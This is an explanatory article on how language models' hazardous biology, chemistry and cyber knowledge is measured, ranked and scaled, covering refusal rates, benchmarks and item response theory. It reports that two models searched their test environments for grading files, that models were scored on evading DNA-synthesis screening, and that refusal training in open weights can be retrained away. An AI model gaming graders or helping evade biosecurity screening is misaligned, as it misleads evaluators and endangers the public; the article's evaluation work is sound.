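# Comparing the hazardous knowledge of language models on a common scale

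## What is being compared when models are ranked by hazardous knowledge?

Large language models learn from text, and some of what they learn about biology, chemistry and computer security could help a person do serious damage. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use because most of it also has ordinary uses. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, gave the usual example in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026): the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Hazardous knowledge is the part of dual-use knowledge that bears on building or using biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Models differ in how much of it they hold, and developers, independent evaluators and governments now test them and rank them by the results.

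The tests come in three formats. A multiple-choice question lists possible answers, and the model picks one (or, in a harder variant, every correct one). For a rubric-graded question, the model answers in its own words, and a grader checks the answer for points that must appear and points that must not. An agentic task gives the model a goal and software tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and the model works through many steps on its own.

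Public tests mostly measure hazardous knowledge indirectly. *The WMDP Benchmark*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes one of the earliest, which had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity at launch. Its writers excluded questions that reviewers judged especially hazardous and asked instead about knowledge that is correlated with, adjacent to or a component of the dangerous knowledge. A high score is therefore indirect evidence of hazardous knowledge, and what the score means in the real world is a separate question.

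### Four quantities that one score can blur

In these rankings, a model's knowledge is what it answers correctly when it has no training to refuse, no filter blocks its answers, and it has enough time to work.

A model's willingness to answer is separate from its knowledge. A refusal is a response in which the model, or the service around it, declines all or part of a request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 leading models on the same biology research prompts and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. These rates don't measure whether a model could have answered.

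The two quantities can even point in opposite directions. SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that writes several of the main biology tests, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 on questions about high-concern human pathogens. Opus 4 refused over 90% of them. On the few it did answer, it scored higher than GPT-5.5, which refused almost none. (Those few may have been the easier ones, so this is weak evidence that Opus 4 knew more. It is good evidence that its refusals did not come from ignorance.)

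Some public rankings measure only a model's willingness to answer. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model that knows very little biology could in principle score well on it. Other rankings mix willingness with knowledge. SecureBio combines its biology tests into a single Bio Capabilities Index, and its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards and the index counts refusals against them. A lower score on that index therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows less biology.

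What a person can achieve with a model is even further removed from what the model knows. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares three results on one virology troubleshooting test. Experts, who each took part of the test, averaged 22%, novices working with language models scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. If the novices had simply submitted such a model's answers, they would have scored about twice as high. They may have scored lower partly because they used older models, but probably also because they had to ask the right questions and recognise good answers. Laboratory work is harder than a written test, and the only randomised trial in a laboratory so far found no significant uplift for novices.

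The last quantity is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other resources already create. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that this depends on who is using the model. A novice and a state laboratory start with different capabilities, and advice on an experiment supplies neither of them with materials. Motive matters as well as knowledge. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* pointed out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* stated that a worrying result on a capability test does not, by itself, show how much the overall risk of an attack has increased.

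### One question, two models

Suppose a virology test asks for the likely cause of a failed laboratory procedure. Models A and B both know the answer, and each gets it right nine times in ten with every safeguard off. A is a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, and it answers anyone who asks. B refuses to answer, but it is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it.

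By knowledge, A and B tie. By what they will say, A comes out far ahead: a test that marks a refusal as a wrong answer would give A 90% and B zero. (Other ways of scoring refusals would give other results.)

How much more a person can achieve with A than with B depends on the person. An experienced virologist would have found the fault anyway and gains little from either model. A novice gets the right answer from A but may still be unable to carry out the repair, in which case A's lead makes very little difference. Someone with the skill to retrain B so that it stops refusing gets everything from B that A offers.

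Ranking the models by added risk can reverse the order. If an older model that anyone can download already answers the question, A and B both add almost no risk. If no such model exists, B may well add more risk than A, despite its refusals. A's developer can monitor accounts, ban users and quickly tighten its filters, but B's developer can do none of this for copies already on other people's machines. So the same two models can tie on the same question, or either can rank first, without any of these rankings being wrong.

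### The weights and the service around them

Much of the confusion comes from using one name for two things. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that the model uses to turn a prompt into an answer. The weights contain both the model's knowledge and any tendency to decline requests that the developer has trained into it. A response that declines a request is called a model refusal.

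A deployed service adds other components to the model's weights. The most important is the service-level filter, a separate check run by the provider that blocks a request or an answer regardless of what the model would have said. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's protection against cyber misuse as layers: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and detection and disruption of abuse after the fact.

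Variants of one model can have nearly the same knowledge but differ greatly in their willingness to help with hazardous tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of a single checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) under different safeguards, including a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. On a virology knowledge test, the variants all scored between about 59% and 62%, excluding refused questions. On an agentic task about evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, the helpful-only variant refused nothing, an early variant with only the biological filters off refused 2.1% of requests, and every configuration with the full production safeguards refused all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore needs only one entry in a ranking by knowledge but several in a ranking by willingness.

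*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) recorded refusals by provider filters separately from refusals by the models themselves, and found that the filters accounted for more of them in most of the set-ups it tested. A published refusal rate therefore describes a service on a particular date, rather than the model alone. SecureBio has started to repeat one of its refusal tests at intervals. In its first results, *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. The service can also differ between two users on the same day. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run programmes that vet people for access to more advanced capabilities.

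Most of this does not apply to open-weight models. The downloaded files don't include the provider's filter, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further to weaken its refusals. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* explained that the developer also loses much of its ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. The developer can still control what the model knows before releasing it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related data from its training. The company reports that the model scored 81.0% on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, though nobody has independently checked these results. The reduction is modest, but it comes from limiting what the model knows rather than only what it will say.

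Anyone comparing an open model with a closed one therefore has to choose whether to test the closed model with its safeguards on or off. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards when they assessed Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, 24.4%. These scores compare the models' capability, but the publicly available American models have their safeguards on, while Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection, so a member of the public might get more help from Kimi K3.

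### Who uses the comparisons, and for what

Developers use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level set in the company's own safety policy at which stricter safeguards apply. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" capability in cybersecurity in February 2026 and says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. In biology, question-and-answer tests make up much of this testing. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that they accounted for around 40% of the biological evaluations Anthropic had described, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI also considered them the only kind of evaluation whose results outsiders can easily compare numerically across companies and over time. This probably explains why public rankings rely on them so heavily, whatever their weaknesses.

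Independent evaluators have less time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. After SecureBio reported that the early variant seldom refused requests with its filters off, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. A ranking by knowledge alone would not have shown this problem, because the faulty variant scored much like the others.

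Governments want to know how close foreign and open-weight models have come to the best closed ones, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an example from cyber, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Chemistry has much less public data. A partnership between the US centre CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) and the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy argued that governments need their own tests, with the questions held back, because models learn and "overfit" to widely circulated ones.

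### An order and a scale

An order shows only that A ranks above B, whereas a scale also shows how far apart they are. For example, timing a race shows how far apart the runners finished as well as their order.

Equal differences in percentage scores often do not represent equal differences in ability. On the July hacking test, Kimi K3 scored 7.8 points above GLM-5.2 and 44 points below the leading American models. The second gap is between five and six times the first in points, but it would be the same multiple in ability only if every point were equally hard to gain. The points at the top are almost certainly harder, since the leading American models reached full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and the two Chinese models in none. Re-marking the test could change the ratio of the gaps, but it would not change the order of the three as long as better work still earned higher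 marks.

CAISI's chart of American and Chinese models over time uses a scale based on Elo, the chess rating system. On the standard Elo formula, a rise of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. The Decoder described it as a tenfold jump in probability, but a model that already solves half of its tasks cannot become ten times as likely to succeed. Its odds can go from 1:1 to 10:1, which raises its success rate from 50% to about 91%. Another 400 points raises it to about 99%. A model that starts at 5% reaches roughly 34% after gaining 400 points. These gains differ in percentage terms, but each is the same step in odds, so a given distance has the same meaning anywhere on the scale.

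Researchers can build a similar scale for knowledge tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation used it to study what models can do now that they could not do before. They found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information and that the recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. A ranking could not have shown this, because it lists models in order without showing how difficult the tasks they solved were.

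This kind of scale still measures how well models do on the test. Its zero point is set by convention, and without further evidence, no score on it shows that a novice could make a weapon. A government that wants to know whether a gap between models is closing can use the distances on the scale as they are. A developer applying a threshold also has to decide where it falls on the scale, which requires evidence about people and their circumstances.

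## Which tests are used, and what does each one measure?

The main tests of hazardous knowledge measure different things. WMDP mostly covers facts. The Virology Capabilities Test covers the kind of advice an experienced colleague would give at the laboratory bench, and the newest tests require the model to do part of the work itself on a computer. Evaluators have kept writing harder tests largely because the existing ones became too easy for the leading models.

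### WMDP and textbook knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) came out in 2024 and now has 3,668 questions, fewer than at launch. Of these, 1,273 cover biology, 408 cover chemistry and 1,987 cover cybersecurity. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. According to the Center for AI Safety, academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

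The writers began with threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know at each stage. The biology questions follow a project from the first idea through design and construction to testing. The cyber questions follow an intrusion from scouting the target to what the attacker does once inside. (Governments now rely more on hands-on hacking tasks for cyber.)

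WMDP's indirect questions come from the middle of three levels of knowledge, between general science and directly hazardous material. They work as a proxy for hazardous knowledge as long as models that do well on the middle level also tend to do well on the hazardous one. That is probably true of a model trained on ordinary internet text, where the two appear close together. It is less certain for a model whose developer has filtered the most dangerous material out of the training data and kept the rest.

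The Center for AI Safety argues that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine separate facts into a working sequence of steps. Low scores still need careful interpretation, because researchers also use WMDP to check "unlearning" methods, which remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. If a developer adjusts such a method until WMDP scores fall, the drop may partly reflect how well the method fits these particular questions rather than how much knowledge it removed.

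### Saturation and contamination

By early 2025, WMDP no longer separated the leading models well. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) put OpenAI's o1 at around 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. Justen (2025), in *Llms outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that scores on the biology part had levelled off well below 100%, as had scores on PubMedQA and on the biology questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The plateaus suggested both saturation and errors in the questions.

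A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Errors in the answer key can cause this well below a perfect score. Suppose the key is wrong or disputed for one question in ten. A model that can answer all the sound questions scores 90%, plus whatever it gets by luck on the faulty ones. A second model that knows twice as much biology also scores 90%, because there are no more sound questions for it to answer. If the two score 90% and 91%, the extra point probably reflects luck or a tendency to make the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key.

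WMDP is saturated, but it can still show whether a small model, or one trained on filtered data, lacks the hazardous knowledge it tests. Comparing the strongest models requires harder questions, where Ellison and colleagues found most of the recent gains.

Contamination is a different problem, and it can affect a test of any difficulty. It occurs when a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so that the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. For example, a model that would score 60% without contamination scores 64% if it has memorised a random tenth of the questions. It would have answered six in ten of those correctly anyway, so it gains only the other four. It then ranks above an uncontaminated model that scores 62%.

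Contamination can change the ranking of models because it usually won't raise every score equally. Developers collect and clean their training data differently, and outsiders can rarely inspect that data. Anyone can download WMDP, so its scores will always be open to this doubt. Multiple-choice tests can also overstate knowledge without contamination. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training data, found that models can answer some WMDP questions from the wording of the options.

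Chemistry testing has barely moved past this stage. WMDP's 408 chemistry questions are still the main public set relevant to weapons, and they have all the problems above. Choosing them was also difficult because questions on a single topic, such as obtaining or making a substance, vary widely in how hazardous they are. The writers therefore gathered questions near the boundary of what they considered sensitive. Scale AI's DualChem is larger, and its questions are kept private, which makes contamination less likely but prevents outsiders from examining them. Two written tests are limited evidence for ranking models on chemistry, and neither gives the public nearly the range of evidence available in biology.

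### Troubleshooting in the laboratory

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests skills closer to biologists' everyday work. Its multiple-choice questions cover reading figures, manipulating DNA sequences, planning cloning experiments and checking laboratory protocols. AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 78% on the protocol section, ProtocolQA, just below the expert average of 79%. OpenAI has also used its own open-ended version of ProtocolQA, so two scores under that name may come from different tests.

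The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is narrower and much harder. Its original version has 322 questions, many with images, and 57 expert virologists helped develop it. A typical question describes a problem with an experiment and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and leave out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

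Because of this marking rule, VCT scores look low compared with scores on a four-option test. Someone who flips a coin for each statement gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. If a person judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and the judgements are independent, their chance of getting an *n*-statement question right is *p* to the power *n*. On five-statement questions, someone who judges about 74% of statements correctly scores about 22%, and someone who judges about 88% correctly scores about 52%.

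Those two scores are close to real ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. Under the simplified model above, the experts judged about three-quarters of the statements correctly despite their low average.

Epoch AI considered VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, mainly because VCT's writers aimed to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up through experience and rarely write down. They wanted problems that were relevant to working with animal viruses and whose answers a search engine would not find. LAB-Bench builds on published information about biology in general, and WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz. A weakness of ProtocolQA is that its writers created the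 problems by planting errors in public protocols. Real mistakes may look different, and an attacker could download the correct protocol.

Epoch AI preferred VCT but had reservations. Some tacit knowledge is physical, like the hand skills a technician learns by repetition, and no written test can measure it. A test question also supplies the relevant details, which someone in a laboratory would have to notice for themselves. Epoch AI therefore thought that a model beating experts on VCT made it more credible that the model could help amateurs, but remained sceptical of inferring this from any test in this format. AI Frontiers went further and treated VCT scores as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability. Both agree that VCT covers more practical knowledge than earlier tests, but they disagree about how much the remaining differences from laboratory work matter, and more questions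 of the same type could not settle that. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, by SecureBio's Cai, adds that VCT measures only single answers, without the back-and-forth that a person seeking help would normally have.

### How far the scores have moved

Justen tested 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, on eight biology benchmarks, running each benchmark ten times per model. Over that period, the best score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled, and the top model at the end, o3, scored twice as high as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on LAB-Bench's cloning questions and on the biology parts of WMDP and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). Built-in extended reasoning typically improved a model's scores, but prompting a model to write out its steps made little difference.

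AI Frontiers compared each model's score on the full VCT with those of individual experts, using only the questions each expert had answered. GPT-4o scored at the 53rd percentile of experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 75th and o3 at the 95th. A year later, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert, which SecureBio had previously seen only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro do. Newer models have since scored higher.

Since Justen's study, models anyone can download have also reached this level. Reflection AI, an American developer, tested its open-weight model, Beam, alongside 12 others. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had the highest VCT score, 56.4%, on a set of questions where experts averaged 21.1%.

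These figures can't all go into one list, because "VCT" now covers several sets of questions. SecureBio released a revised version in July 2026 with 279 questions, and Reflection AI used only the 107 that need no image. Beam scored 52% on those, the same as GPT-5.5's score on the original 322 questions. Because the questions differ, the matching scores don't show that the two models know the same amount of virology.

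VCT is probably not saturated yet. Anthropic described it as saturated in 2025 because its model had passed the expert average, but Epoch AI thought this was likely a mistake. A model can pass the expert average and still have room to improve. The best score at the time was 43.8%, and for that to be the ceiling, more than half of the questions would have to be faulty, which is implausible after the review they went through. Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is, because some questions are so specialised that experts disagree about the answers.

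### SecureBio's non-public tests

SecureBio has built three more written tests that it has not released publicly. According to its *2025 in Review*, each is meant to measure a different capability relevant to real misuse, beyond textbook knowledge.

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine molecular biology laboratory techniques. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) applies VCT's approach to a small group of pathogens that experts consider especially worrying. Both use VCT's all-or-nothing marking. World Class Biology (WCB) is meant to measure knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It has 96 rubric-graded questions across 46 research scenarios.

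The table combines SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 with the best open-weight results from Reflection AI.

| Test | Size and format | Expert reference | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 questions, many with images; the revised version has 279, of which 107 are text-only | Mean 22.1% (original); 21.1% (revised, text-only) | 52.0% (original) | GLM-5.2, 56.4% (revised, text-only) |
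| MBCT | 200 questions, text-only | Median below 33% | 56.2% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| HPCT | 100 questions, text-only | Median below 31% | 64.7% | Beam, 61% |
| WCB | 96 open-ended questions, text-only | Mean below 14% | 53.2% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |

The last two columns don't amount to a measurement of the gap between closed and open models. Apart from the two versions of VCT, Reflection AI used an HPCT release dated three months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. For WCB it used a jury of three language models, and all three were also contestants in its comparison. A model may be lenient towards answers that resemble its own, so some of the differences on WCB could come from the grading. (A few older OpenAI models score higher than GPT-5.5 on WCB, and on some of the other tests too, once refused questions are left out.)

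Small differences within a column can also mean very little. Beam came first on HPCT, but five models scored between 60% and 61%, and on a 100-question test one percentage point is one question. Beam came eighth on both MBCT and WCB. All 13 models, including the lowest scorer at 48.3%, beat the expert reference on HPCT, so by late 2026 that reference no longer distinguished between them.

The experts' scores are not directly comparable with the models' scores, because experts usually answered only the questions in their own field. On WCB, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, and that expert had answered only two questions. Once models outscore all the available experts, human scores also stop being useful for measuring further progress. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* describes measuring scientific ability beyond that point as a pressing and neglected problem.

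Keeping questions private lowers the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it. Reflection AI ran SecureBio's tests itself, so at least one developer has had copies, and outsiders have to trust developers to keep such copies out of training data. Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions. Inconsistent testing conditions are another source of error. SecureBio has addressed this with a public dashboard, opened in June 2026, for which it runs models from nine companies with identical configurations. Those scores are safer to compare than scores collected from each developer's own report.

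### Doing the work: ABC-Bench

Written tests measure whether a model can give a good answer, while SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) measures whether it can complete tasks with software tools. Its three tasks are to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a company could manufacture and a laboratory could rejoin, to get a sequence past DNA-synthesis companies' screening, and to write code for a liquid-handling robot. These tasks correspond to steps on a possible route to obtaining a hazardous sequence, but they cover only part of it.

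In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) ran eight models ten times on each task, with partial credit for meeting some of the criteria. They also paid biologists to attempt the tasks in up to five hours each. The biologists all had a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. They averaged 0.33 out of 1 on fragment design, 0.22 on screening evasion and 0.20 on the robot task. Every model that attempted a task beat the median biologist on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores on the robot task. So did Claude Opus 4.6 on fragment design, although it refused more than half of those attempts. The best score on screening evasion was 0.78, by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

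The human scores probably understate what biologists can do. All three tasks require programming, and a biologist designing fragments would normally use a dedicated web tool or work by hand. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* acknowledges that experts fell behind most consistently in coding. It suggests that screening evasion may be the most relevant comparison for security, because it depends more on biological creativity and humans were most competitive at it. That task also has no published method for a model to follow, which probably explains the lower scores.

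The robot task is the only one whose results the researchers checked in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions from photographs and a kit manual, and a human assistant passed error messages back to it. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, apparently because it received every error and could correct it, whereas in simulation it did not always check its own work. An agentic score therefore depends on how much feedback the set-up provides as well as on the model's knowledge.

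Fragment design is close to saturation. When Reflection AI ran it under a stricter rule that an attempt had to pass all four checks, three open-weight models succeeded every time, and 11 of the 13 models solved each of the ten sequences at least once in three tries. Scores still vary widely on screening evasion, which the same jury of language models graded. Kimi K3 led with an average of 46.2%, and Beam averaged 27.9%. If only the best of three attempts on each sequence counts, Beam rises to 51.6% and from eleventh place to fifth. The best-of-three score is more relevant for users who can tell a good attempt from a bad one, and the average is more relevant for novices, who often can't.

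In agentic tests, a model can also look for the marking scheme. During fragment design, Beam and another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, searched their test environments for files about the grading. Neither found anything useful, but the search could have raised their scores if the test had been carelessly built.

### Using other biology models: ABLE

Specialised AI models can predict or design proteins, but using them well has traditionally required training. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can operate these tools for a user. The job is to redesign a protein from a virus that infects humans, and the researchers withheld the name of the virus and the properties involved. ABLE divides the job into a planning task followed by eight steps, from finding the protein's structure to choosing the best designs.

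Seven of the 15 models tested, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, refused every task. Among the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best overall. Eleven specialists also attempted three of the tasks. They averaged 0.55 on planning and 0.70 on choosing between finished designs, while the best model score on each was 0.92. On running a design tool, the most hands-on task, the specialists' average matched the best model score of 0.86.

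ABLE shows especially clearly how an average can mislead. Gemini 3 Pro's mean score over the eight steps was about 0.82, counting partial credit, but its rates of complete success were 100%, 100%, 30%, 30%, 100%, 50%, 100% and 60%. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying such rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole workflow, which gives 2.7%, or about one attempt in 37. This estimate is rough because it treats the steps as independent. It could be too high, because each prompt included the correct answers to earlier steps where the model needed them. It could also be too low, because a user could retry failed steps and a design might work without earning full marks. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model with a nonzero estimate, since every other model had at least one step that it never completed in ten tries.

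Other scores on ABLE partly reflect whether a model keeps working. DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before using any tools and averaged 0.29 on running the design tool. In the runs where it kept going, it averaged 0.97. There were few such runs, but the difference is far too large to attribute to knowledge of protein design.

ABLE also gave a result that may reflect memorisation. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came last on running the design tool but scored best on identifying the parts of the protein that must stay unchanged. It did little or no searching for that step, and Cai and colleagues suspected it was reproducing its training data. The reference answers came from published research, so the model may have learned them from the same papers that virologists read. That would be a legitimate success on a test of knowledge. It would be contamination only if the model had seen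 the test itself, and the score alone can't show which happened.

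## How are results from different tests put on one scale?

Averaging percentages is the simplest way to combine several tests, but the average depends heavily on which tests a model took. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 54% on VCT, 60% on MBCT and 68% on WCB. Its average could therefore range from 54% if it took only VCT to 68% if it took only WCB. If it took only VCT, a rival model that took only WCB and scored 60% would rank above it, even though GPT-5.6 Sol scores about eight points higher than the rival on WCB.

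Giving every model every test would remove this problem, but evaluators rarely have the time or the access. Averaging would also still treat all points as equal. If two models score 40% and 60% on a hard test and both score 95% on an easy one, averaging halves the gap between them, even though the easy test gives no information about which is better.

Some indexes adjust for part of this. *UBio ARCK* (2026), a set of life-science tests, has a leaderboard that corrects scores for lucky guesses before averaging them. A second index, built from the same results, weights its three groups of tests at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which reflects its makers' judgement of how much each group should count. *UBio ARCK* leaves out Anthropic's Claude models, which refused a substantial share of the questions.

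### Item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who had taken different exams. It estimates how hard each question is from the results themselves, so nobody has to choose weights. The version most relevant here has two parameters for each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P(correct) is the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly. Each model has an ability, which stays the same for every question, and each question has a difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. The letter *a* stands for the question's slope, or discrimination, and exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets.

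When ability equals difficulty, the power is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the chance is one half. A question's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model has an even chance of getting it right. The chance rises towards 100% as ability increases above that point and falls towards zero as ability decreases below it, which gives an S-shaped curve. The slope controls how quickly the chance changes. A model ten points above the difficulty has a 73% chance at a slope of 0.1 and an 88% chance at a slope of 0.2.

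Expressed as the odds of a correct answer, the formula simplifies to exp(a(ability − difficulty)), where a is the slope. At a slope of 0.1, every ten points of ability multiply the odds by about 2.7. Elo's chess formula has the same shape but uses one fixed slope for every contest, which fits language models badly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to 192 models on eight safety tests and found that the questions' slopes varied roughly tenfold within every test. Those tests covered refusals and truthfulness rather than biology, but there is no obvious reason why biology questions would vary less.

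Researchers estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. They start from a table showing which model got which question right, and a program searches for the values that best fit the whole table. A question counts as hard if able models miss it, and a model counts as able if it answers hard questions, so the program keeps adjusting the values for models and questions until they are consistent with each other. A model that was tested on only some of the questions still gets an ability on the common scale.

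Multiple-choice scores first need to be corrected for guessing. The formula allows scores to fall to zero, but random guessing on WMDP gets 25% on average. One correction is to subtract those 25 points and divide by the 75 points above chance, so a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%.

The formula also assumes that a model's answers to different questions are independent once its ability is known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption is more doubtful for some AI tests than for others. It is probably doubtful for WCB, because its 96 questions share 46 research scenarios. A model that misunderstands one scenario may get several questions wrong. Counting these as separate pieces of evidence would make the estimate of its ability seem more certain than it is.

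### A worked example

The same formula works for a whole test if the expected score takes the place of P(correct). Turned around, it gives a model's ability from its score:

ability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes exp. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, but the first has a difficulty of 140 and the second 150. Model A takes only the first and scores 60%. Its odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405. Dividing by the slope gives about 4.05, and adding the difficulty of 140 puts A at about 144.1.

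Model B takes only the second test and scores 40%. Its odds are 0.4/0.6, whose logarithm is about −0.405, so B is 4.05 points below 150, at about 145.9. B ranks higher even though its test score is 20 percentage points lower.

Putting these abilities back into the formula gives the score each model would probably have got on the test it didn't take. B comes out about four points ahead on both tests. A would have got about 36% on the second, where B got 40%, and B would have got about 64% on the first, where A got 60%.

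These results assume that the second test is ten points harder. If it were five points harder, B's score would be 140.9 and A would rank first. The order changes when the difference is about eight points, so the ranking is wrong if the ten-point estimate is more than about two points too high.

### Why some models must take both tests

Nobody could estimate the difference between A and B if every model had taken only one of the tests. If the difficulty of the second test and the ability of every model that took it all rose or fell by 20 points, each model would still be exactly as far from its test's difficulty, so the formula would predict the same scores. The results would fit equally well with B ahead of A by 2 points, ahead by 22 or behind by 18.

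A third model, C, that has taken both tests makes it possible to compare their difficulty. Suppose C scores 60% on the first and about 36% on the second. The logarithm of its odds of answering correctly falls by about one, which at a slope of 0.1 means the second test is about ten points harder.

One such model is enough only if evaluators already know the slopes. Otherwise they need at least two, with different abilities. If a stronger model, D, beats C by one unit of log-odds on the first test and by two on the second, the second test has twice the slope. Real scores are noisy, so evaluators want many more than two models.

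The linking models' scores also affect where every other model is placed on the scale. Suppose C had been trained on the first test's questions. Its inflated score would make that test look easier than it is, so the fit would underestimate every model that had taken only that test, even if those models were not contaminated.

Two tests that have no models in common can also be linked through a third test. Epoch AI published scores for three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school-level problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (problems up to research level). No model in that data has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. OTIS Mock AIME connects them, because five models took both it and GSM8K, and more than 30 took both it and FrontierMath. The original GPT-4, for example, scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 87% on OTIS Mock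 AIME and 25% on FrontierMath.

The first link in this chain is weak. All five models scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, where the curves are nearly flat and a small change in score means a large change in estimated ability. (Epoch AI's full index includes many other tests that help to connect the two.)

Linking is also the right way to compare scores from different versions of VCT. GPT-5.5 and Beam, for example, both scored 52%, but on different versions. An evaluator could treat the two versions as separate tests, run several models on both, and estimate how much harder one is than the other. GPT-5.5 and Beam would then probably land at different points on the scale.

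### The Epoch Capabilities Index

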